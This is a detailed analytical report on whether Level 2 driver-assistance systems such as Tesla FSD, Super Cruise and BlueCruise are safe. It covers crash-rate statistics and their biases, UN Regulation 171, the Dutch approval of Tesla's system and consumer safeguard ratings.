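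That limit is too high to be reassuring. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data supporting its application for European approval, includes a rough benchmark. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had 0.21 crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or similar restraint per million highway miles. At that rate, 4.5 million miles would produce about one such crash on average, with a 38% chance of none. Manual driving could therefore easily have produced the same crash-free record, and the data cannot rule out a rate three times as high as the manual one.

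Crashes can also occur without a notification. The crash that Leslie and colleagues linked to Super Cruise was serious enough for a police report but did not trigger a notification.

Deaths are much rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. NHTSA counted 40,901 road deaths in 2023, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), which makes the average about 1.24 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is no higher than this average, its users would have to drive about 242 million miles without a death. The two Super Cruise studies together cover less than 2% of that distance.

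Even 242 million miles is too few, because the national rate is the wrong baseline. Drivers use Level 2 mostly on limited-access highways, which have no intersections, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Their crash rate per mile was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads. Comparing Level 2 on highways with manual driving on all roads will show a large benefit even if the system does nothing to prevent crashes.

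| Baseline | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|---|
| All US roads | 1.24 | 242 million |
| Interstates, if their share of deaths equals their share of crashes | 0.48 | 630 million |

The second row probably overstates the distance, because crashes at highway speed are more likely to be fatal. The right figure is likely between the two.

A system that matched the national rate would almost certainly fail this test, because it would average three deaths over 242 million miles. A more practical aim is to estimate the death rate to within about 20%, which takes roughly 96 deaths, or 7.7 billion miles at the national rate. Researchers therefore resort to more frequent events, such as hard braking.

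GM's and Ford's customers have each driven at least a billion miles hands-free, so a reliable count of deaths now matters as much as mileage. Three people died in the two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, which would be a low number for a billion miles if there were no other deaths. But Ford did not learn of either crash from the car, so it may not know of every death.

### Nissans and BMWs with and without the option

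Other studies compare the crash rates of cars of the same model with and without Level 2, whether or not the driver had it on. IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have done this for the Nissan Rogue and for BMW and Mini models to find out whether Level 2 reduces crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking already achieves.

In a 2021 HLDI analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, such as when a driver hits the car ahead. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist did not reduce these claims further.

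BMWs and Minis with the same crash-avoidance features had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, again made no significant difference. Cicchino later found that BMWs with ACC also had a better version of automatic emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds. ACC may therefore have contributed little to the larger reduction.

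HLDI collects data from insurers of 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but the data don't include the type of road. IIHS (2024) notes that any benefit on highways could go undetected among the many claims for low-speed bumps. Cicchino, a senior researcher at IIHS, therefore used police records from 17 states and looked only at the types of crash that Level 2 might prevent. She estimated mileage from odometer readings.

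The table compares cars that had Level 2 with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance features. A ratio below 1 means the cars with Level 2 had fewer crashes per mile. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
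| BMW and Mini, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

In the first column, the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist have a rate of these highway crashes about a quarter lower than those without it, but something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Their advantage was even larger on slow local roads, where people seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only behind another vehicle.

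Headlights are a likely candidate. The gap in lane departures was larger in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive differently. (IIHS's press release exaggerates one of the results. It states that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 44% fewer lane departures than Rogues with no lane-keeping features, but the ratio in Cicchino's paper is 0.66, a reduction of 34%.)

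The evidence supports IIHS president David Harkey's conclusion that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" only in the sense that nobody has shown a safety benefit. It does not show that Level 2 is harmless. For example, if BMW owners used Driving Assistant Plus for 15% of their highway miles and it doubled their risk of leaving the lane while it was on, their overall rate on highways would rise by 15%. The resulting ratio of 1.15 is still within Cicchino's interval.

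Cicchino had no data on how much owners used the systems, and her mileage estimates did not separate highways from other roads. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But rear-end crashes and unintentional lane departures on interstates made up only 6% of all police-reported crashes in 2021. Cicchino calculates that if drivers used Level 2 for half of their interstate miles, even a perfect system could prevent at most about 3% of crashes, and automatic emergency braking already prevents some of those.

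### Bigger studies of other features

Larger studies have appeared since, but they do not isolate Level 2. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a program in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. It covers 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers and crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than those without it.

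Lane centering is the closest feature to Level 2 that PARTS studied. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance had 5% fewer single-vehicle road departures than cars with neither. Cars that also had lane centering had 4% fewer (confidence interval 1% to 8%). In the follow-up study on injuries, the reduction in road departures with moderate or worse injuries was 9.2% without lane centering and 10.6% with it. Lane centering added no clear benefit in either study.

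PARTS knew which features the factory had installed, but not whether drivers had them on. Some of the cars with lane centering may not have had a Level 2 system at all. The estimated benefit of the package with lane centering was lowest on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, where drivers would be most likely to use lane centering. PARTS calls its results by speed limit unintuitive. If most drivers leave lane centering off most of the time, these figures provide little evidence about what happens when it is on.

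The Michigan team's latest study with GM, from May 2026, also leaves the question open. UMTRI reports that automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57% and lane keeping assistance reduced single-vehicle road departures with injuries by 14%. GM (2026) describes the findings as evidence for its "safety and driver assistance features", but neither announcement gives a result for Super Cruise. These features act in an emergency and work in cars that people drive manually, so the reductions aren't evidence that Level 2 is safe.

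In 2022, Leslie and colleagues recommended repeating their analysis of Super Cruise as data accumulated. The 2026 study matched about 700,000 crashes, and far more GM cars now have Super Cruise, so a much better analysis of it should be possible.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes the best-known crash rates for Level 2, as quarterly figures for miles driven per crash. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* notes that the Autopilot figure had worsened for the third quarter in a row. Electrek considers such changes over time the main value of the series, but Tesla stopped publishing it for more than a year and changed earlier figures when it resumed.

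For FSD, Tesla counts "major collisions", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. According to Drive Tesla Canada, Tesla reported in February 2026 that manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one major collision every 2.2 million miles. Tesla's figure was 855,000 miles for older Teslas without those features and 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

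In its European application, Tesla gives more detailed data for North America from January to October 2025. The totals work out to one major collision every 5.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one every 2.0 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The Dutch vehicle authority took part in an audit of the data over several months.

| Type of road | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual driving, with active safety features | Ratio |
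|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

This breakdown answers part of the oldest objection to Tesla's figures, that drivers use the automation mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer anyway. In the 2025 data, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Ignoring road type, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving. If FSD miles had been split among the four road types in the same proportions as manual miles, the difference would have been 48%.

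Road type matters even more for the Autopilot series, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 2.4 times as many major collisions per mile on all roads combined as on highways alone. This difference could account for a large part of Autopilot's sixfold advantage. According to Cicchino, the researcher Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures in 2024 to account for the amount of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

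### Objections and replies

In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they object to the comparison with the average American driver. Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, but for the national figure it uses crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Many of those crashes are milder, so the average driver looks worse. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars of any brand crash less.

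Tesla replies that the tow-away data are the closest match among the federal sources it considered. The senators argue that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments. Tesla had no comparable national figures for highways, so it estimated the highway "US average" by taking the split between highway and other crashes among manually driven Teslas and applying it to the national average.

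Tesla's better reply is that the comparison within its own fleet does not depend on any of this, because both sides use the same definition of a crash and the same data system. The comparison also reduces a problem that Electrek raised about Autopilot, that Tesla owners tend to be richer and keener on technology than other drivers. But owners who use FSD may still differ from those who don't. The FSD figures also include only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. Tesla does not mention this restriction for the manual group, which may therefore include older cars.

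The most serious remaining problem is that drivers choose when to use the system. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose major collisions are five times as frequent per mile in difficult conditions as in easy ones, and that difficult conditions make up 30% of manual highway miles but only 5% of FSD highway miles. FSD would then show 45% fewer major highway collisions per mile, the same reduction Tesla reports, even if it prevented none. Selection that strong may be unlikely, but weaker selection could still explain part of the difference.

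The senators also object to how Tesla attributes crashes. Tesla assigns a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over six seconds before a crash because the system was making a mistake, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. Tesla says that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. A 30-second window can include crashes unrelated to the automation, since a car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in that time.

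Some crashes may also be missing because the impact destroyed the equipment that would have reported them. That could happen in manual driving too, so it biases the comparison only if it happens more often with FSD. Tesla counted 142 major highway collisions with FSD, whereas the manual rate would have produced about 257. About 115 crashes would have to be missing or misattributed to close the gap, which seems too many for destroyed equipment alone to explain.

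Together, Tesla's figures make it unlikely that FSD causes a large increase in serious crashes, but they do not show whether it reduces them, or by how much. Tesla could settle this with data it already has by comparing crash rates with and without FSD for the same driver on the same stretch of road at a similar time of day, as the Michigan researchers did for hard braking.

The application also includes a rare comparison of drivers' condition with and without the automation. On highways, Tesla's monitoring system recorded 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. Tesla concludes that drivers are less tired when using FSD. But its cars have reportedly suggested FSD to drivers who seem drowsy. If those drivers then switch it on, their fatigue may already have been recorded under manual driving, which would make FSD look better than it is. The figures also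 cover only 1.6 million FSD miles and measure fatigue rather than how often drivers look away.

### What the federal crash reports lack

Crash reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order can't be turned into crash rates to check these claims, because carmakers don't have to report how many cars have the system or how far people drive with it on. The order also leaves out crashes in which the driver was driving manually throughout, so even with mileage data there would be no manual-driving baseline from the same cars.

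Critics cannot get a reliable crash rate simply by dividing the number of reports by the mileage Tesla publishes, because the order and Tesla use different time windows and different definitions of a crash, and the reports cover both Autopilot and FSD. Senator Markey's office says Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to sort the crashes by road type or cause. The order also excludes near misses and traffic violations, which are more frequent than crashes and could reveal a problem sooner.

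NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to rank companies. It can serve that purpose without mileage data, because a cluster of similar crashes can justify an investigation even when the crash rate is unknown. But carmakers use crash rates to promote their systems, and NHTSA does not require them to have those rates independently verified.

The senators want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, the number of cars in use, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the methods behind any public claim about safety. Carmakers would also have to report mileage and crashes for manual driving in the same cars, to make comparison possible.

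## The safety case and what regulators accept

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For Level 2 driver assistance, the argument consists of five claims, each needing its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver normally watches the road | Video of owners over months, compared with the same people driving manually on similar roads | Counts of attention reminders |
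| 2. The monitoring system detects lapses | Independent eye tracking, compared with the monitor's verdict moment by moment | The monitor's own log |
| 3. Alerts restore attention | How long drivers keep watching after an alert | The share of alerts that did not escalate |
| 4. The driver takes over in time | Responses to hazards the car failed to detect | Response times to takeover requests |
| 5. Crashes do not exceed those of manual driving | Crash rates for similar drivers, roads and traffic | Crashes per mile on all roads combined |

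Serious crashes are so rare that proving the fifth claim directly can take hundreds of millions of miles, and a new system has driven almost none. Carmakers and regulators therefore have to rely on the first four claims when they decide whether a system can go on sale.

The San Antonio crash shows why the evidence in the right-hand column is not enough. The Ford's log recorded an attentive driver and two alerts that had not escalated.

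The fourth claim is the hardest to test because the most dangerous hazards come with no alert, and the response times in the Super Cruise logs measure only how fast drivers react to a flashing light.

A safety case also covers only its stated use. Data on trained drivers aged 25 to 54 on highways are weak evidence about a 93-year-old in city traffic, and a month-long trial can't show how people behave in their second year of ownership.

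### A simple model of missed hazards

A calculation links the fourth claim to the fifth. Suppose a system encounters *h* hazards per mile that will cause a crash unless the driver acts. If the driver misses a share *q* of them, these hazards cause *h* × *q* crashes per mile.

Suppose the system fails to handle one hazard every 10,000 miles, or ten per 100,000 miles, and manual driving has 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, roughly the US average for all roads. To stay within that crash rate, the driver can miss at most one in 50 of the unhandled hazards.

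A system ten times better meets only one such hazard per 100,000 miles, so the limit rises to 20%. A driver who still misses 2% crashes a tenth as often as in manual driving. But the gain disappears if the better system makes the driver ten times as likely to miss a hazard.

| System and driver | Unhandled hazards per 100,000 miles | Share missed | Crashes per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
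| Ten times better, same driver | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Ten times better, less attentive driver | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

The 20% miss rate that a tenfold rise would produce is possible, at least under conditions designed to produce misses. After half an hour of nearly faultless automation, 21 of Victor's 76 test-track drivers (28%) hit an obstacle they were looking at. Nobody has measured how quickly misses rise as systems improve.

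The 2% limit also depends on the type of road. If the ratio of the interstate crash rate to the average is what Cicchino's figures imply, interstates have about 0.08 crashes per 100,000 miles. A driver assistance system that fails to handle one hazard per 10,000 highway miles would then need a driver who misses fewer than one in 100 of those hazards.

The value of *h* for a real system is hard to know. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, director of the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, praised Tesla's progress but warned that its system will get something wrong, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. If every such error led to a crash unless the driver intervened, the driver could miss only 0.1% to 0.2% of them. Many errors, such as choosing the wrong lane, are surely milder and don't count toward *h*. A carmaker could estimate *h* by replaying interventions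 in simulation to see which ones prevented a crash.

Measuring *q* is difficult too. The Tesla owners in MIT's study had no late or missed responses, but that record is compatible with a true rate of 2.7 per 100,000 Autopilot miles. If each late or missed response caused a crash, the crash rate would be 13 times the rate of 0.2 for manual driving. Most would not, but the example shows that confirming a low miss rate takes a lot of data.

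Drivers can fail to respond to a hazard because they are looking away or because they see it and don't act. Suppose a driver looks away 8% of the time, a figure based on the Virginia Tech video, and responds to every hazard that arises while they are watching. To stay within the 2% limit, that driver could miss at most a quarter of the hazards that arise while they are looking away.

### What the model leaves out

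The most important omission is crashes with Level 2 on that don't involve an unhandled hazard, such as when another driver hits the car from behind. If *B* is the rate of these crashes, the fifth claim requires *h* × *q* + *B* to be no higher than 0.2. The 2% limit holds only if *B* is zero, meaning that the system prevents all of these crashes.

If the system instead reduces other crashes to 0.16 per 100,000 miles, that leaves room for only 0.04 crashes from missed hazards, and the driver can miss just 0.4% of hazards. Drivers can miss more hazards without undermining the safety case if the system prevents more crashes. The case therefore depends heavily on evidence of what ACC and lane centering prevent beyond automatic emergency braking.

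The model also counts all crashes equally, regardless of severity. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it noted that crashes are often severe when neither the system nor the driver reacts, because the car hits the obstacle at high speed. Driving with a system could therefore result in as many crashes as manual driving but more deaths.

Another problem is that *q* is an average over hazards, which can differ from an average over time. Suppose a driver would miss 2% of hazards by day and 10% at night, and does a fifth of their driving at night. The average over time is 3.6%, but if 60% of the unhandled hazards occur at night, the driver will miss 6.8% of them. The error can also go the other way, since drivers look away less in heavy traffic, where many hazards arise.

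Some crashes happen because drivers are used to the system but it is not on. Carscoops reports that Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years when he wrongly assumed it was engaged, bent down to pick up his phone and crashed into oncoming traffic. He suffered a concussion and broken bones. A crash database would probably list this as manual driving, which would make Level 2 look safer by comparison.

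### The timers in UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 is the main international rule for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It took effect in September 2024, and 61 parties, including the EU, now apply it. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) addresses the second and third claims in most detail.

The car must monitor both the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. Gaze is the main test of visual attention, although the car can use head position when it cannot determine gaze. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away. The original version sets these latest times for each stage at speeds above 10 km/h (6 mph):

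| Stage | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Attention reminder | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Escalation with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Takeover request | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car starts to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

These limits are far stricter than the two minutes and 15 seconds that Consumer Reports measured in a Hyundai. Even so, a car at 65 mph travels about a third of a mile in 18 seconds. The timers shorten long lapses but do little about a hazard that appears two seconds after the driver looks away. Before the rule was final, Mütze (2024), the automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based nonprofit, argued for shorter limits in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted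 Driving*.

The regulation is less precise about repeated short glances. A driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for a "sufficient duration" of at least 200 milliseconds. The San Antonio driver's two 0.4-second looks at the road would meet that minimum. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for several short looks away in a row, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation sets no number. How well a car would detect inattention in a driver like him therefore depends on the strategy the manufacturer proposes and the approval authority accepts.

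The lockout rule is weak because it requires manufacturers to disable the system for the rest of the drive only after a driver's inattention has caused the car to start more than one emergency stop. Super Cruise, by contrast, locks drivers out the first time they let the alerts run on too long.

UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning that the driver is thinking about something other than driving. It also warns that drivers are likely to supervise less as systems get better, which is the same trade-off as in the hazard model. The regulation requires manufacturers to have strategies against overreliance, but not to measure how owners' attention changes over months of use.

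### How the rules came to allow free hands

The original regulation required reminders to hold the wheel and left placeholders for hands-free rules. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding on September 26, 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). These amendments introduced rules for systems that omit the reminders or start maneuvers such as lane changes by themselves, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024).

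The UN's vehicle-regulation body adopted a second set, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that the new text lets cars start maneuvers by themselves with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all types of road. Late changes extended hands-free use to "highway-like" roads, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as having no marked pedestrian crossings, rail crossings or intersections at road level. The 02 series also tightens the rules on monitoring and warnings.

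At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that wrote the amendments replied that each new version was meant to add uses, not to fix safety problems in the last one. The meeting's chair then said safety data from any delegation would be welcome, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

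That exchange suggests that the regulators expanded hands-free use without first measuring how drivers behaved under the existing rules. The 01 series had been binding for less than four months, so there was little to measure yet. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the new features brought Level 2 too close to automated driving.

### What carmakers have to report

Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to monitor their systems in use. They must notify the approval authority of any crash they learn of if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it, and the crash injured someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag or similar device. They then investigate whether the system was involved.

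At least once a year, they must also report:

- the number of serious crashes known to them
- the number of cars with the system and the distance driven with it
- how often cars tried to stop because the driver was unresponsive
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of distance driven with the speed set above the detected limit.

An authority can use the mileage to calculate crash rates, which it can't do with the reports that NHTSA collects. But carmakers don't have to provide comparable figures for manual driving. The list also omits attention reminders, lockouts and long glances away from the road, so an authority could receive every required report without learning whether drivers watch the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, after a late change in the 02 series, the item on other switch-offs covers those that occur while the car detects driver disengagement.

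The count of switch-offs is no substitute for *h*, because it covers only limits and faults that the system recognized.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's supervised self-driving system. The system goes beyond what Regulation 171 permits, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Article 39 lets a national authority approve new technology that existing rules don't allow if it is at least as safe as those rules require. At first, the approval applies only in the country that grants it.

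Tesla's application to Tesla's European regulators includes requests for these exemptions:

- to leave out reminders to hold the wheel on roads other than highways, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually
- to start maneuvers on those roads by itself
- to start maneuvers even when the car has detected driver disengagement or is giving a warning
- to corner harder than the regulation allows
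- to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the surrounding traffic.

The request about driver disengagement is the most directly relevant to the safety case. Regulation 171 forbids a car to start a maneuver while it is warning the driver about inattention. With the exemption, a car could begin a turn across traffic just after classifying the driver as inattentive. There may be a good reason for this, since a car that doesn't turn could block an intersection. But the argument then depends on the software handling the turn without the driver's help, which a Level 2 safety case can't assume.

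The testing was extensive for a vehicle approval. Electrek (2026) reported more than 1.6 million kilometers on EU roads, over 13,000 rides with customers and more than 4,500 test-track scenarios. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the agency did more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours, including in busy cities and extreme weather.

Such tests can show how well the software drives and whether the alerts work as designed, but they provide little evidence about crashes. RDW used data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) of European driving. Manually driven Teslas in North America average about half of one major collision over that distance. The data also came from test vehicles, whose drivers may well have been more careful than owners.

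Outsiders can't check how RDW weighed this evidence. Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested it in 2024. RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval, so it cannot always disclose the details. That may justify withholding source code or camera designs, but it is a weaker reason to withhold how often the monitor misses a driver looking at a phone, which the second claim depends on.

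### What the critics asked

ETSC sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. RDW had stated publicly that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety." In ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), Mütze asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, which EU law already requires. He cited IIHS's finding of little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though that finding is about older highway systems and doesn't show that Tesla's system has no benefit.

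Several of Mütze's other questions concern claims in the safety case. He asked how the car determines that a driver's hands are available to take the wheel, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone. He asked how accurate the monitoring is, how much hands-free driving slows reactions, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months. He also asked whether RDW knew about NHTSA's investigations of the system.

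RDW argued in April that European and American software versions are not comparable. If so, neither NHTSA's findings nor the North American crash rates in Tesla's European application automatically apply in Europe. RDW can't fairly dismiss NHTSA's unfavorable findings on those grounds while relying on Tesla's favorable crash rates.

In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. RDW, the Dutch regulator, says it didn't rely on those statistics. It also denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen Tesla's approval.

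RDW said it had compared European test vehicles using the system against recent Teslas that lacked it. It also said that its data experts had independently reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and that it had checked whether the data were complete and accurate. This answers part of the criticism, because RDW did not rely on the flawed comparison with the average American driver. But its explanation includes no crash rates, no figures on how well the camera detects lapses, and nothing about how drivers behave after months of use.

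RDW also changed its safety claim. In April, it said that strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June, it said the system was "at least as safe" as the others. Both times, it compared Level 2 systems with each other, which doesn't establish whether any of them is as safe as manual driving.

Tesla relies mainly on a camera to address driver inattention. Under its application, drivers could take their hands off the wheel in cities only with visual monitoring, and RDW says that a driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention temporarily loses access to the system. Drivers in the Netherlands must also pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch it on. The evidence on hands-free driving supports the use of a camera, but it comes mostly from highways. Popa also reports that owners have defeated the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs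 of themselves.

### Twenty-four million kilometers in the Netherlands

RDW's strongest reply in June was that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers (15 million miles) in the Netherlands with the system on, without any "relevant incidents". At the North American rates in Tesla's application, there would have been seven or eight major collisions over that distance with manual driving and about three with the system on.

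RDW does not define "relevant", so the number may exclude crashes that RDW or Tesla judged unrelated to the system. If it does, it cannot be compared with a crash rate for manual driving. Zero serious crashes of any kind would be a good result, although Dutch roads are safer than American ones.

The distance averages only about 600 kilometers (370 miles) per car over roughly two months. Many of these owners were probably still in the cautious phase that researchers found among new Pilot Assist users. Later figures will be more informative, and RDW is well placed to get them because it temporarily requires monthly rather than yearly reports. It could ask Tesla for the number of attention reminders and lockouts per 1,000 kilometers, by month of ownership, and publish the trend without revealing trade secrets.

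### The possible vote on December 15

Other countries can recognize the Dutch approval without repeating the tests. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so, according to Popa. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands by late November.

EU-wide approval requires a majority vote of the member states in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported another postponement, and a vote could now take place on December 15, 2026. Emirates 24|7's *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported on December 4 that France will vote in favor.

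The version the committee votes on may differ from the one the Dutch approved. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before getting EU-wide approval. According to ETSC, Sweden has indicated that it may oppose the system because of how it handles speed limits. A driver has less time to take over when the car is speeding, so this objection concerns the fourth claim as well as traffic law.

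ETSC also objects to the process in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), complaining that an unelected committee could, behind closed doors, allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of one country's approval. The vote is partly a technical judgment about one product, but it would also decide for the whole EU whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel among pedestrians and cyclists, which the UN's own 02 series does not allow.

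### Selling first in the United States

The United States does not require government approval before a car is sold. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards sets time limits for driver monitoring like the ones in Regulation 171. NHTSA can investigate after vehicles are sold and require a recall, as it did with Autopilot.

| | European Union | United States |
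|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority tests and approves the system | The carmaker certifies its own vehicle |
| Driver monitoring | Maximum times for each alert | No equivalent federal limits |
| Reporting of serious crashes | System on within the previous 5 seconds | System on within the previous 30 seconds |
| Mileage with the system on | Carmaker must report it to the authority | No requirement to report it |
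| Crash investigation | No central EU agency | NHTSA and the NTSB |

American carmakers can therefore sell a system without showing anyone evidence for the five claims. Other road users bear some of the risk while NHTSA gathers enough crash reports to identify a defect. The advantage is that problems eventually become public. Almost everything known about how supervision fails in serious crashes comes from American investigations, including the second-by-second record of the driver's gaze in the San Antonio crash.

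European authorities learn more about a system before it goes on sale than US regulators do, but pre-sale tests can't show how owners will behave after a year, and no EU agency investigates crashes involving these systems. ETSC wants a European road safety agency to do so, and describes Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States. National authorities do have a shared database for exchanging information on incidents, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* describes a supplement to Regulation 171 that gives guidance on using it.

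Software updates add to the difference. An American carmaker can change the timers or the camera software overnight without asking NHTSA first. RDW's slides on the Article 39 process list the effect of software updates on the exemptions among the matters to assess after approval. Such assessments should prevent a carmaker from getting approval with strict monitoring and then relaxing it.

### Safeguard ratings and assisted-driving grades

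Two consumer rating programs also put pressure on carmakers. IIHS rates only the safeguards against misuse, not how well a system recognizes obstacles. Its ratings therefore cover features that might reduce *q* in the hazard model but leave out *h*.

To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and whether the driver's hands are ready to steer. It must escalate quickly through several kinds of alert and, if the driver doesn't respond, slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out of the system. IIHS also expects the driver to start or confirm every lane change, and the system to let the driver steer along with it. The system must not work if the driver is unbelted or has switched off automatic emergency braking.

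In the first round, published in March 2024, none of the 14 systems earned a good rating. The Lexus Teammate system was rated acceptable, and Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. The other 11 were rated poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Tesla's supervised self-driving system. Most of them lacked several safeguards, but at least one system did well on each safeguard, so the technology already existed.

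The ratings apply to software from that time, and IIHS has not shown that a better rating means fewer crashes. Its criteria are reasonable because they come from research on attention and misuse, but they are a checklist of features, so a car could meet all of them with a camera that often fails to notice a phone held in front of the windshield.

Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grades, introduced in 2020, also depend on how well the car drives. Each car gets a score out of 100 for vehicle assistance, which covers steering and speed control, and another for driver engagement, which covers monitoring, the driver's ability to steer along with the system, and whether the marketing is honest. Only the lower of these two scores counts. Euro NCAP then adds a score out of 100 for safety backup, which covers how well the car handles an emergency or an unresponsive driver. The total determines whether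 the grade is entry, moderate, good or very good.

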